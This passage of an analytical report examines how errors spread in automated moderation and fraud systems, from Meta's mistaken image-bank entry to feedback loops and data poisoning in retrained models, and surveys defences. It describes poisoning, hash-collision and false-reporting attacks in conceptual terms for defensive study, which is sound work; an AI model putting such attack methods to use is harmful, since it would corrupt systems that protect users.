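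Because the cartoon broke no rule, reviewers must have decided the five unsuccessful appeals wrongly. The 210 successful appeals restored only the individual posts, and users who get their posts back have little reason to take the matter further. A user who had apparently lost one of the five took the case to the Board, which led to the correction of the bank.

### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

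The Board made three recommendations in September 2022. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations don't.

| Recommendation | What the Board wanted to see | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Review bank entries that cause many successful appeals | The appeal rates that trigger a review, and confirmation that all banks of banned content have such reviews | Declared complete in November 2023 without giving the rates |
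| Limit the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it if it is wrong | A target time and a year of data on meeting it | A 36-hour target for reviewing sudden spikes, with work still in progress in the report for the second half of 2024 |
| Publish the error rates of banks for each policy | Figures in Meta's regular enforcement report | Declined |

In its first response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said it expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a bank entry after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals against it. For instance, a breaker requiring ten successes and a success rate of at least 50% would almost certainly have stopped the cartoon's entry early in the run of 215 appeals. Counting only successful appeals matters because a group that wanted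 a banned video back could easily file thousands of unsuccessful ones.

In May, Meta (2023) said that some banks now required at least three reviewers to agree, and that staff periodically searched the banks for poor entries. In November, Meta (2023) reported that a working group was standardising how teams managed their banks, and declared the first recommendation complete. Meta promised to reassess frequently overturned entries "where applicable", which fell short of the Board's request that it confirm every such bank had this safeguard.

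In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta described the clearest improvement, software that detects when a bank entry is matching a large volume of harmless posts. The software suspends action on the matches until staff review the entry, which Meta expects them to do within 36 hours. A delay by staff should now leave posts up, whereas in the cartoon's case removals continued while the alert waited for attention.

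This helps only if there is a spike. An entry that wrongly removed three posts a month might never trigger the system, and the people who posted them would have to rely on ordinary appeals. The Board has since asked Meta to build something similar for banned symbols, such as a terrorist group's emblem. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta was still assessing that request.

Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that figures for one stage of moderation could mislead because a later stage may correct the errors. The cartoon case shows the weakness in this argument, since the bank kept removing other posts even as later reviewers corrected 210 removals. A figure that covered only final outcomes would count those 210 cases as successes and would not show that they all came from one uncorrected entry.

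### When an appeal corrects the source

A successful appeal reverses the removal of one post, but the image bank stays uncorrected until somebody traces that removal to the entry that caused it and changes the entry.

| Action | Copies already removed | Future copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one appeal | One copy returns | The bank keeps removing them |
| Pause the bank entry | They stay down | They stay up while staff review the image |
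| Delete the bank entry | They stay down unless staff also restore them | They stay up unless another system flags them |
| Add the image to an "ignore" bank | They stay down unless staff also restore them | The bank helps prevent further false positives |
| Reverse every match | All copies return | The bank removes them again unless staff also change the entry |

In May 2023, some of Meta's teams were making this connection by hand, searching overturned removals for groups of posts that might have matched the same wrong entry. Meta hoped to automate the work that year to shorten the delay between accepting an appeal and correcting the bank.

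Users can't easily help correct the bank, because they may know only that Meta removed a post for supporting a criminal organisation. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended telling people when a removal came from a match, letting them appeal against the bank entry, and letting moderators challenge entries too. Letting moderators do so seems sensible, because each of the reviewers who accepted the 210 appeals had already judged the image, and pressing a button marked "this should not be in the bank" would have taken little extra time.

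False matches can also come from faulty matching software. For the first quarter of 2022, Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 posts that it had wrongly flagged because of a bug in its matching technology. The Center for Democracy & Technology discussed these as mistaken additions to the bank, but a bug could just as well make correct entries match the wrong posts. In that case, engineers would have to repair the software, because deleting entries wouldn't help.

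### What appeal statistics measure

A reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is different from the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wronged users appeal and 1% of the others do, the platform receives 200 justified appeals and 980 unjustified ones. Reviewers who judged every case correctly would reverse 17% of the appealed removals, although only 2% of all removals were wrong. If wronged users stopped appealing, the reversal rate would fall without any improvement in moderation.

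An overall appeal success rate can also hide a bad bank entry. If a platform had 100,000 other appeals with a success rate of 17.0%, the cartoon's 215 appeals would raise the overall rate only to 17.2%, even though 98% of them succeeded. The entry stands out if the platform groups appeals by bank entry.

The Board has separately asked Meta to publish the number of automated removals under each rule and the proportion reversed after human review. In its report for the second half of 2024, Meta said it was preparing an overview of its accuracy to share confidentially with the Board. The overview may help the Board, but outside researchers couldn't use it to compare Meta with other platforms.

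### Coordinated false reports

The cartoon's removal began with a sincere mistake, but people can also try to cause mistakes by reporting posts they know to be harmless. This is a form of what Bursztein calls feedback weaponization. The motives he lists include revenge and covering the attacker's tracks. In 2017, for example, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores.

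Bursztein writes that attackers have often added fake likes to other people's content, sometimes to get the platform to wrongly punish the owner for buying them. A platform therefore can't assume that whoever appears to benefit from manipulation is responsible for it.

If a ranking system counts reports directly, as Twitter's did in 2023, mass reports may reduce the reach of a target's posts without any moderator making a decision. Reports can also bring a harmless post to a moderator who might wrongly remove it. If moderators wrongly remove 3% of the harmless posts they review, a group that gets them to review 1,000 such posts causes about 30 removals. The moderators are no less accurate than before, but they are reviewing posts they wouldn't otherwise have seen.

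Some of these images could then enter a bank. If two reviewers had to agree and their mistakes were independent, about one of the 1,000 images would get in. With three reviewers, the expected number would be 0.03. But reviewers follow the same guidelines, and the same image may mislead all of them. With two reviewers, if half the images that fooled the first also fooled the second, 15 would get in.

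Reviewers may also all lack the same evidence. In a case about a poem on political protests in Argentina, the Board asked Meta to show moderators every image in a post, even when the system sends them only one for review.

Governments can also request action through formal orders. Meta (2025) counted 1,965 orders about Facebook from authorities in EU countries in one reporting period, of which 118 concerned criminal organisations. An official order isn't a false report, and the count doesn't show whether any of the content entered a matching bank. If it did, a mistaken order could affect every copy of an image instead of only the post named in the order.

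There is good evidence that people coordinate feedback against targets, but the damage they do is much harder to measure. Bursztein, for example, doesn't report how far CNN's ranking fell. False reports are also difficult to measure in principle, because a hundred identical reports could come from an organised group that is lying or from viewers who sincerely object to the post.

### Images made to match

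An attacker might also exploit the matching itself. A perceptual hash reduces a detailed picture to a short code, so many different pictures must share the same code. Researchers have published ways to alter a picture so that its hash matches that of an unrelated picture, which is called a collision.

An attacker could alter a harmless picture so that its hash matches a banned one, and the platform would then remove the altered picture when somebody posted it. The attacker would have to persuade other people to post it, which limits the damage. A more serious attack would be to make an offensive picture with the same hash as a popular harmless one. If moderators correctly banned the offensive picture, the platform would start removing the popular one too. This resembles the attack in which junk files with matching checksums nearly made Microsoft's antivirus software block genuine programs.

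An experiment on a hash function alone can't show whether the second attack would work on a platform. The offensive picture would still have to reach a moderator and then enter a bank, and many successful appeals might lead the platform to pause the entry. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that anyone used a collision in the Colombian case.

### Suspended accounts and AI moderators

A wrong match can also count against the person who posted the image. When Meta reversed the cartoon removals, it had to cancel "strikes" (recorded violations) and limits on what users could do. Suppose a platform suspends an account after five strikes, and a teacher has posted one cartoon on five pages. If a bank searches old posts and gives a strike for each match, a single wrong entry could get her account suspended. Her record would show five violations, though they all came from one mistake.

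Turner (2026) announced in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board would, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. The review could check whether Meta reconsiders a suspension after finding that one of the strikes behind it was wrong, since restoring the posts alone wouldn't give the teacher her account back.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company is beginning to enforce its rules with more advanced AI systems, which it tested in 2025 and expects to be more accurate. An AI system that can read a caption could recognise news reporting, which image matching can't do. But three runs of the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so they would be a poor substitute for three reviewers.

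### Is automatic removal worth the errors?

Platforms have good reasons to use matching banks. After a gunman attacked people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Meta added several versions of his video to a bank to find and remove copies. Without the bank, moderators would have had to watch the killings repeatedly while the video spread.

Matching images against a bank is also much faster than human review. In the second quarter of 2024, the median report in Meta's channel for partner organisations took 0.87 days to process, whereas a bank can stop a known image before anyone sees it. Banks of harmless images save time too, because moderators don't have to keep clearing the same picture.

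The same speed makes a wrong entry more harmful. The Center for Democracy & Technology suggests removing a match automatically only if the image would break the rules in every context, and sending other matches to a moderator. This would protect most reporting and political satire, but moderators would have more work and see more disturbing images.

The Colombian appeals give some idea of how much it would help to have moderators check matches before removal. When people reviewed individual copies of the cartoon on appeal, they cleared 98% of them. Moderators might clear fewer, because they wouldn't have a user's objection in front of them and might defer to the bank. But even if they had cleared only half, far fewer users would have lost a post, and Meta would have had evidence that the cartoon didn't belong in the bank before anyone appealed.

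## When an injected error grows and when it dies out

The mistaken bank entry for the Colombian cartoon removed many posts, but those removals didn't add other images to the bank, so the mistake affected only copies of that cartoon. In a pipeline that retrains on its own verdicts, a mistake can spread to other cases. A false fraud label changes the next model, which wrongly flags similar customers. Analysts confirm some of those flags, and these become new false labels.

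### Loop gain

Whether such errors multiply depends on the loop gain, g, the average number of new false labels that one false label causes in the next retraining cycle. It is the product of two numbers:

g = (new false flags per false label) × (share of those flags that survive review and return as labels)

Pellow could estimate the first number by training one copy of its model with the false labels and one without, then counting the legitimate payments that only the first copy flags.

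In an invented example, an attacker gets payments from 100 honest customers labelled as fraud, and each false label makes the next model flag four more honest customers. If analysts wrongly confirm 15% of the new flags, each false label produces g = 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 new ones. The 100 labels lead to 60 more, then 36, and the total approaches 100/(1 − 0.6) = 250. If overloaded analysts confirm 30%, g is 1.2 and each cycle adds more false labels than the one before.

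| Further cycles | Total false labels if g = 0.6 | Total false labels if g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 220 |
| 3 | 218 | 537 |
| 5 | 238 | 993 |
| 10 | 249 | 3,215 |

A verdict takes two to three months to reach Pellow's model, so ten cycles would last roughly two years.

A gain below 1 makes an error die out only if the attacker stops. If he injects 100 false labels every cycle and the gain is 0.6, the number of new false labels per cycle rises and levels off at 250.

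### How alert volume changes the gain

The survival rate can double even if analysts are as careful as before. Suppose they can open 600 alerts a day, nearly all of them false, and wrongly confirm 15% of the false ones. Pellow refuses the payments in any alerts they don't open. The gain then depends on whether Pellow labels those refusals as fraud or leaves them out of the training data.

| Alerts per day | Share opened | g if unopened alerts count as fraud | g if Pellow leaves them out |
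|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 680 | 88% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 730 | 82% | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| 1,540 | 39% | 2.68 | 0.23 |

With the first policy, 80 extra alerts a day are enough to bring the gain to 1. An attacker could trigger these alerts without changing any labels, for instance by making odd-looking purchases with his own cards. The last row matches the earlier example in which a corrupted feature tripled the false-positive rate.

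Leaving out the unopened alerts lowers the loop gain, but the outcomes of those payments are still missing. If Pellow released the payments instead, false fraud labels would die out faster, but any undisputed frauds among them would be falsely labeled "legitimate", and those errors would have their own loop gain.

### Why growth levels off

A gain of 1.2 can't last, because a false label mostly affects customers who resemble the one it describes, and the number of such customers is limited. Suppose 5,000 honest customers resemble the original 100, and each can receive only one false label. As more of them receive one, each new label leads to fewer others. The gain falls below 1 once a sixth of the group has false labels. The total reaches about 1,560 after ten cycles instead of 3,215, and levels off just below 2,000.

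That is still about two in five of the group. But if Pellow had a million customers, it would be only 0.2% of them and would barely change the company-wide refusal rate.

### A loop with simulated doctors

The closest experiment to this calculation comes from medicine. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) used about 31,000 patient records to simulate a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts death and the doctors believe it, they may switch the patient to palliative care. The patient then dies, and the recorded death makes the false prediction look correct. In the simulation, each false positive became a "died" label with a probability that represented how much the doctors trusted the model.

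The model began with a false-positive rate of 20%, and the researchers reset its threshold after every update to keep it there. They chose each threshold using data that included the false labels, so the rate stayed on target by that measure. But when the doctors trusted the model completely, its false-positive rate on clean test data kept rising over 50 updates. Its ROC AUC stayed stable because it still ranked patients about as well as before. The rise in false positives was fastest when the model learned only from the newest data, slower when it kept the original clean records, and much smaller when the doctors were sceptical.

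A follow-up by the same team, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), suggests that it matters which errors survive, as well as how many. In its simulation, one model had a false-positive rate of 20%, but half of its errors were corrected at random. Another had a rate of 10%, and all of its errors became labels. Both put about the same number of false labels into the first update, yet the model with the random corrections deteriorated considerably less. Adjusting a model's threshold to lower its error rate removes only borderline errors, whereas random correction also removes some that the model is confident about.

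If Pellow's analysts relied on the same corrupted feature as the model, they would tend to miss errors about the same kind of customer rather than correct errors at random. A 15% survival rate for errors might therefore do more harm at Pellow than in the simulation.

### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved that repeated retraining converges under a general condition. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data, as when a bank charges more interest to a borrower it considers risky and so makes a default more likely. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). In repeated retraining, the company fits a new model to data from that distribution, deploys it and repeats the process.

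The condition involves three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the training loss curves upward around the best-fitting model. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. If two models are a distance d apart, their retrained versions are at most (εβ/γ)d apart, so εβ/γ works like a worst-case loop gain. When ε is less than γ/β, this gain is below 1 and retraining converges on a single stable model.

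One of the paper's examples, with numbers filled in, produces the same kind of sum as Pellow's false labels. Suppose a trait shifts the probability of an outcome by 0.2, and acting on the model's predictions adds a quarter of the predicted shift to that 0.2. The first model estimates the shift at 0.2, the second at 0.25 and the third at 0.2625. The estimates approach 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.267.

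A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that can meet the convergence condition even though its only stable model is the worst available. At Pellow, a stable model could keep refusing the same honest travellers indefinitely.

The theorem also requires that a given model produce the same data whenever the company uses it. This condition can hold when people game the model by a fixed rule, such as loan applicants who change how many credit lines they hold, but it fails when an attacker changes tactics after Pellow repairs a feature.

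An attacker can also make the data more sensitive to small changes in the model. If payments are blocked at a score of 75 and he sends 1,000 that all score 74, a tiny change that raises their scores by one point will block them all. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme example in which the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A fraud ring could have a similar effect by moving to whichever of two shops the latest model rates as less risky.

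An attacker doesn't control whether the loss meets its conditions, because that depends on the company's choice of model, but neural networks often fail to meet them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version in which the loss has to be strongly convex only in the model's predictions, not in its parameters. This version still assumes a fixed response to each model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the original conditions fails. Retraining may still converge in practice.

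### How far fresh labels limit the damage

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a narrower case in which each round adds m new labels from people and k labels from the current model. They measured bias as the average difference, in some chosen respect, between the model's labels and the original human ones. If training never adds more than δ to the bias already in the data, the total bias never exceeds δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow.

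With 40 human labels for every 60 from the model, the multiplier is 2.5, the same as for a loop gain of 0.6. With one human label in every hundred, it is 100. With no fresh labels, the multiplier has no bound. This is the case for malware detectors that label their own new training files, and *ADAPT* (2025) calls the errors they reinforce "self-poisoning".

The bound is useful only if δ is small, which depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the more likely label marks everyone as a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that assigns "nurse" at random two thirds of the time preserves the original proportions. Pellow's blocking threshold resembles the first model. If 60% of payments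 with a certain pattern are fraudulent, it blocks them all, and labelling every blocked payment as fraud raises the recorded fraud rate for that pattern to 100%.

Their guarantee assumes that the fresh labels are clean, but an attacker can supply some of them. In the earlier example, a spammer with 2,000 mailboxes filed 99% of the "not spam" reports, and all of them would have counted as human labels. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of cases never changes, but attackers choose which payments to make, and refused customers may leave. Even when both assumptions hold, the bound applies to an average, which can hide severe errors about one small shop.

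### Errors that vanish or spread without limit

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, examine the long-run distribution of a model's errors when some of its predictions return as training data. They assume that a fixed curve, squeezed or stretched at each step, always bounds this distribution. The errors shrink to zero if the squeezing continues without limit, and spread out without limit if the stretching does.

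The labels partly reflect the model's own earlier predictions, so an error of zero doesn't show that the model is accurate. A company that judged its model by these labels would see measured accuracy improve as new predictions came to match earlier ones.

Veprikov and colleagues tested the theorem with simple linear models on 2,000 artificial examples. The errors vanished when the model's exact predictions always replaced the true values, but they spread when the replacements were very noisy. The errors hardly changed when only 10% of the values were replaced, with moderate noise.

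The theorem allows the process to change over time, so it can still apply when an attacker changes tactics. But it relies on a bounding curve that Veprikov and colleagues don't derive for any real system. If an attacker keeps one small group of customers mislabelled while the model does well on everyone else, the group's errors form a separate cluster that neither vanishes nor spreads. The theorem doesn't predict what happens next in that case. The experiments had no attacker, and their simulated users followed the model to the same degree throughout.

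### Poisoning models that update continuously

Some systems adjust their models with every new batch of data, so an attacker can watch the effect of one batch before preparing the next. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this to prepare an image classifier for a sudden failure. Their attacker altered the training images so slightly that accuracy stayed close to normal, then triggered the failure with one more batch. In simulated online learning, that batch usually cut accuracy by 3 to 12 percentage points. The paper's introduction highlights a much larger fall, from 82% to 28%, but in that case the attacker altered the model's updates directly, which a card thief can't do.

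Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated upper limits on the long-run damage from an attacker who sees everything the model does. The limits apply to estimates of an average and to linear classifiers, if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data and can submit only permitted values.

A running average shows why these limits help. If honest payments average €42 and the attacker supplies 5% of payments at a permitted maximum of €300, the long-run average is 0.95 × 42 + 0.05 × 300, or about €55. He can't push it higher by changing when he sends his payments. But in a fraud detector that learns from accepted payments, his share may grow, because a successful attack gets more of his payments accepted and so into the next training data.

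*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies models that learn from a sequence of datasets and limit how much each dataset can change them. A defence can guarantee that such a model still converges on the best available answer if the attacker poisons only a finite number of datasets, even with very large changes. It can also guarantee this if the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the datasets with limited noise that averages to zero.

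No such guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons a constant fraction of the data and consistently pushes it in one direction, even by limited amounts. The defender can't reliably distinguish the push from a real change in behaviour, which the model is supposed to learn. The proof shows only that some cases defeat every defence of this type, so a particular attack may still fail. But the theory offers no guarantee against a fraudster who gradually increases his purchases.

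### Would one error bring down the whole system?

Some feedback corrects errors, which is the strongest reason to doubt that an injected error will keep growing. Cardholders dispute frauds that the model missed, refused customers complain, and users appeal against removals. If such corrections removed half of the surviving false labels before the next retraining, a gain of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and the error would shrink. A company can also accept some high-scoring payments at random, which gives it labels that don't depend on the model's decision.

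Checks help much less when they share a weakness. Suppose a false flag must pass three checks, each of which misses 30% of errors. If the checks are independent, 2.7% of errors survive, so with four flags per label the gain is about 0.11. If all three rely on the same corrupted feature and miss the same errors, 30% survive and the gain is 1.2 again.

Missing outcomes also make errors harder to correct. *Monitoring Machine Learning-Based Risk Prediction Algorithms in the Presence of Performativity* describes the same problem in hospitals. Doctors treat the patients a model rates as high-risk, so the untreated patients, whose outcomes still test the prediction, are disproportionately those it rated as low-risk. Pellow likewise sees outcomes mainly for payments its model rated as safe.

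Missed frauds are therefore easier to correct than wrongful refusals, and a collapse of the whole system seems less likely than a lasting error about one group. The average gain can be below 1 even while errors about one group are growing. Suppose nine in ten false labels have a gain of 0.5 and the rest, all about travellers, have a gain of 1.5. The average is 0.6, but if errors about travellers mostly cause more errors about travellers, they will grow until few unaffected travellers remain.

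A failure can also be systemic without any loop gain, because an error's initial spread depends on shared components. Cloudflare's faulty file disrupted much of its network within minutes, and no model had to retrain on it. Loop gain determines whether an error multiplies after that initial spread.

No published experiment appears to have tested the full chain with an attacker, working analysts and a blocklist. Adam and colleagues let predictions influence the labels used for retraining, but they used random numbers in place of doctors and included no attacker. Paladini and colleagues included an attacker and a bank that retrained its model, but the bank froze accounts automatically, without analyst review. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research. The four flags per label in Pellow's example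 are therefore a guess, and the number at a real company could be several times higher or lower.

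## Detecting, limiting and undoing the damage

Pellow can lower its loop gain without knowing the exact value. It can check features before models use them, limit how much any one source can influence its labels, test each new model, and make blocks easier to reverse. Most of these defences reduce speed or accuracy or take up staff time, and the evidence for many of them comes from engineering experience rather than experiments.

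### Checking features before models use them

Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a versioned copy of any outside signal that may change without warning. The model keeps using the frozen version until the team has checked the new one. When Pellow's supplier added hotel networks to its list of anonymising services, the number of payments the list marked rose from 2,000 to 10,000. If Pellow had first tried the new list on last month's payments, it would have seen the jump before it affected any customer. But somebody has to maintain several versions, and frozen copies go out of date, so thieves could use a new anonymising service for days before Pellow's model recognised it.

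Simple checks of format and range take less work. OWASP recommends them, and they could have caught the encoding fault at Meta that made two features about 30,000 times larger. A check for duplicate rows would have stopped Cloudflare's faulty file. But OWASP warns that standard quality checks aren't enough against deliberate changes. For example, a range check wouldn't stop a thief who raises Ines's average payment to €171, because that is an ordinary average.

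Sculley and colleagues also recommend passing alerts along the pipeline. If the supplier's update fails, the system that controls Pellow's model should receive an alert, and if the model fails, so should every program that uses its scores. Pellow can only send alerts to the programs it knows about, which is another reason to restrict access to the score log.

Records of origin help show whether somebody has tampered with stored data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, recommends a signed ledger that lets staff add entries but not alter old ones. It also recommends cryptographic hashes. Unlike the perceptual hashes in a matching bank, these change completely if the data changes at all. If the database fails its check before a training run, the team should abort the run and audit the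 data.

Hashes work well against one cheap attack on public image collections. Some collections contain only web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures there. According to the NSA guidance, buying enough domains to poison one such collection can cost as little as $60. A hash recorded when the collection was made would reveal the swap, but it can't show that the original data was true. If a merchant files a false fraud report, the ledger will preserve it unchanged. The ledger will be useful mainly later, when Pellow wants to find everything that merchant reported.

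### Cloudflare's staged releases

On 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after a faulty feature file caused an outage at Cloudflare, the company had another, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Both times, Cloudflare had sent a configuration change to its whole network within seconds. It released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and automatically reversed a release if something went wrong. It hadn't applied this method to configuration changes.

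Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that a new system called Snapstone now packages each change for products that handle customers' traffic, releases it gradually, monitors the network and undoes the change if there is a problem. If the Bot Management software can't read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If there is no old file, it "fails open" and lets traffic through. Cloudflare expects that the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it.

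That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible because the November file made the new proxy crash, and a crash is easy to detect. A poisoned feature might not cause a crash, so health checks would have to monitor scores as well as errors to catch one, or to catch the zeros that the old proxy produced in November. The old file could also be poisoned, since the software has only confirmed that it loaded properly. Attackers who know that a system fails open also have a reason to make it fail.

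Staged release also delays updates. Cloudflare produces a new feature file every five minutes, so a release with four ten-minute stages would leave the last customers eight versions behind. Cloudflare can still release often by letting releases overlap. In one week it started more than 50 staged deployments of the system that runs customers' programs.

### Limiting the influence of any one source

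Bursztein advises companies to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. Companies can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

Suppose a spammer's 2,000 accounts each report 50 messages as "not spam", 100,000 in total. A cap of five reports per account would reduce this to 10,000. Alternatively, if an account's second report counted as half a report, its third as a third and so on, its 50 reports would count as about 4.5, and the total would be about 9,000. Either rule would also reduce the influence of an honest person who reports a lot of mail, and neither would affect the spammer in the earlier example, whose accounts each reported a single message.

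Such limits make an attack more expensive, but they also encourage attackers to get more accounts. Bursztein writes that the industry's widespread use of per-account and per-address limits is a major reason for the busy black market in accounts and addresses.

An email provider could give more weight to users whose past reports were correct. It would have to judge those reports by something other than its own filter, or it would learn to trust whoever agreed with the filter. Even then, an attacker could report honestly for months before starting to lie.

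Agreement between sources is another possible test. For data collected from the web, the NSA guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. As with antivirus verdicts, though, agreement is weak evidence if the sources copy one another.

### Recording where a label came from

Sculley and colleagues argue that a prediction should carry information about the model that produced it. Pellow could do the same with its labels.

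| Origin of the label | Independent of Pellow's model? |
|---|---|
| A cardholder disputes a payment that Pellow accepted | Mostly, though cardholders can lie or make mistakes |
| An analyst phones the cardholder | Mostly, though the model chose which case to check |
| An analyst decides from the screen that shows the score | No |
| The payment matched the blocklist | No |
| Nobody disputed the payment within 60 days | Partly, but silence isn't confirmation |

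Pellow could then train only on independent labels, but it would lose a lot of data. In an earlier example, Pellow caught 700 of 1,000 frauds and cardholders reported another 200. If Pellow kept only the cardholders' reports, it would throw away almost four-fifths of its fraud examples, and the next model might no longer recognise the frauds that the current one catches.

A compromise would be to give labels from Pellow's own decisions half the normal weight. If a label's influence is proportional to its weight, a loop gain of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and false labels would die out instead of multiplying.

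### Filtering the training data

OWASP suggests two thresholds for unusual training examples, so that the company removes the most unusual ones automatically and sends the moderately unusual ones to staff. This filtering can also remove rare but genuine cases, such as Ines's lens. OWASP adds that skilled attackers can make poisoned examples resemble normal data.

In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that filters work better when poisoned examples make up a large share of the data than when there are only a few. Poisoning can also target a subgroup, such as one shop's customers, and researchers have proved that no filter can protect every subgroup in every case.

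Some methods give a limited guarantee by splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each and taking a majority vote. Suppose Pellow trains 51 models and 40 of them classify a payment as fraudulent. An attacker would have to change 15 votes to reverse the result, which would take at least 15 poisoned examples, each in a different part.

Fifteen examples isn't much protection against someone who can plant 100. Splitting 1,000 frauds into 51 parts would also leave each model with only about 20 to learn from. Pellow could improve the method by putting all of a merchant's reports into the same part, so that one dishonest merchant could change only one vote.

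Pellow could also use Paladini and colleagues' artificial frauds, although this would produce more false positives. Another option is to require several filters to agree, as Dolejš and colleagues did, and lose some clean data.

### Testing a retrained model

Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a fixed set of known attacks and normal cases that each new model must classify accurately before the company uses it. This check can stop a poisoned model even if nobody has found the poisoned examples.

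Suppose Pellow's golden dataset has 10,000 cases, including 200 honest travellers. The old model wrongly refuses four of the travellers and the new one refuses 14. Those ten extra errors raise the overall error rate by only 0.1 percentage points, but they raise the refusal rate for travellers from 2% to 7%. Pellow would notice only if it looked at travellers separately. An attack on a shop that isn't in the dataset wouldn't show up in the results. Staff also have to check the cases carefully and replace them as fraud changes.

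The company can also test the new model in a "dark launch", in which both the old and new models score the same live payments but only the old model's scores have any effect. Pellow can then compare the two without waiting 60 days for labels. The comparison shows where the models disagree but not which one is right, and if both are poisoned, they may agree.

Comparing the new model with a much older one could expose the gradual loop that never set off Pellow's alarm. After a year, the two models' refusal rates would differ by 0.6 percentage points. Some of that difference could come from real changes in fraud, so staff would have to investigate.

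Sculley and colleagues also suggest comparing the rate of fraud a model predicts with the rate in the labels. They call this check surprisingly useful, especially when a team runs it separately for different groups. But if Pellow labels every refused payment as fraud, the predictions will match the labels even if both are wrong. To test the model properly, Pellow needs outcomes that the model didn't determine.

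### What a 1% holdout costs and reveals

As in Manapat's example, the company can get such outcomes from a random holdout, a sample of payments that it would normally block but accepts instead. Sculley and colleagues also suggest keeping part of the data free of the model's influence, but they give no costs for either method, so the figures below are invented.

Suppose Pellow blocks 20,000 payments a month, worth €100 each on average. It accepts a random 1% of them, or 200 payments. Sixty days later, cardholders have disputed 120 and the other 80 appear to be legitimate.

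| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost to fraud | 120 × €100 | €12,000 |
| Dispute fees | 120 × €20 | €2,400 |
| Profit on honest sales | 80 × €20 | −€1,600 |
| Net cost per month | | €12,800 |

The holdout suggests that 40% of the blocked payments were legitimate, or about 8,000 a month. With a sample of 200, the true share is probably between 33% and 47%. At €20 of lost profit each, blocking these payments costs the shops €160,000 a month. Pellow couldn't recover all of that without letting in more fraud, but it would know how large the problem was. It would also have to justify exposing 120 cardholders to frauds that its model had caught.

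If a corrupted feature raised the honest share from 40% to 60%, the next holdout would contain about 120 honest payments instead of 80. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce such a difference. But Pellow would need two to three months to get the full result, so the holdout can't replace faster checks.

The holdout also gives little information about small groups. If 400 of the blocked payments came from travellers, the holdout would include only about four of them. Even if all four were legitimate, nearly half of the 400 could still be fraudulent. Pellow could learn more by accepting 25% of the travellers' blocked payments, which would give it 100 cases but cost more.

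The sample should include payments that match the blocklist, because otherwise wrong entries would never be tested. Pellow could leave out cards that their owners have reported stolen, since it already has independent evidence about those. In some fields a holdout would be indefensible. A platform can't leave 1% of child abuse images online, but it can ask moderators to judge a sample of matches without telling them what the bank contains.

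When Pellow retrains, it has to count each payment accepted through a 1% holdout as 100 payments. If a thief made 1,000 suspicious-looking purchases with his own cards and disputed none of them, Pellow would accept about ten and count them as 1,000 honest payments. Capping the number of examples per customer and keeping the selection secret would both help.

### Limiting automatic blocks

Sculley and colleagues recommend action limits, which cap how often a system can take an action before a person has to investigate. Suppose Pellow normally blocks about 80 payments an hour and sets the limit at 250. If a bad feature would suddenly make the model block 2,000 an hour, the limit prevents most of the damage, as it would for a spike with any other cause.

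Pellow then has to decide what to do with the other payments. If it accepts them, a gang that tests thousands of stolen cards at once could use the limit to get through. Holding the payments for review and no longer adding blocklist entries automatically would be safer, but a long queue would delay honest customers. Sculley and colleagues say a limit should be broad enough not to trigger without good reason. But a broad limit also lets some errors through, and this one would allow about 170 extra blocks an hour, or more than 4,000 a day.

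After its November outage, Cloudflare also promised more "kill switches", which let staff turn off a feature across the whole network. A switch can stop a fault that nobody yet understands, but the company loses the feature's protection until the repair is complete.

### Requiring independent evidence before a block

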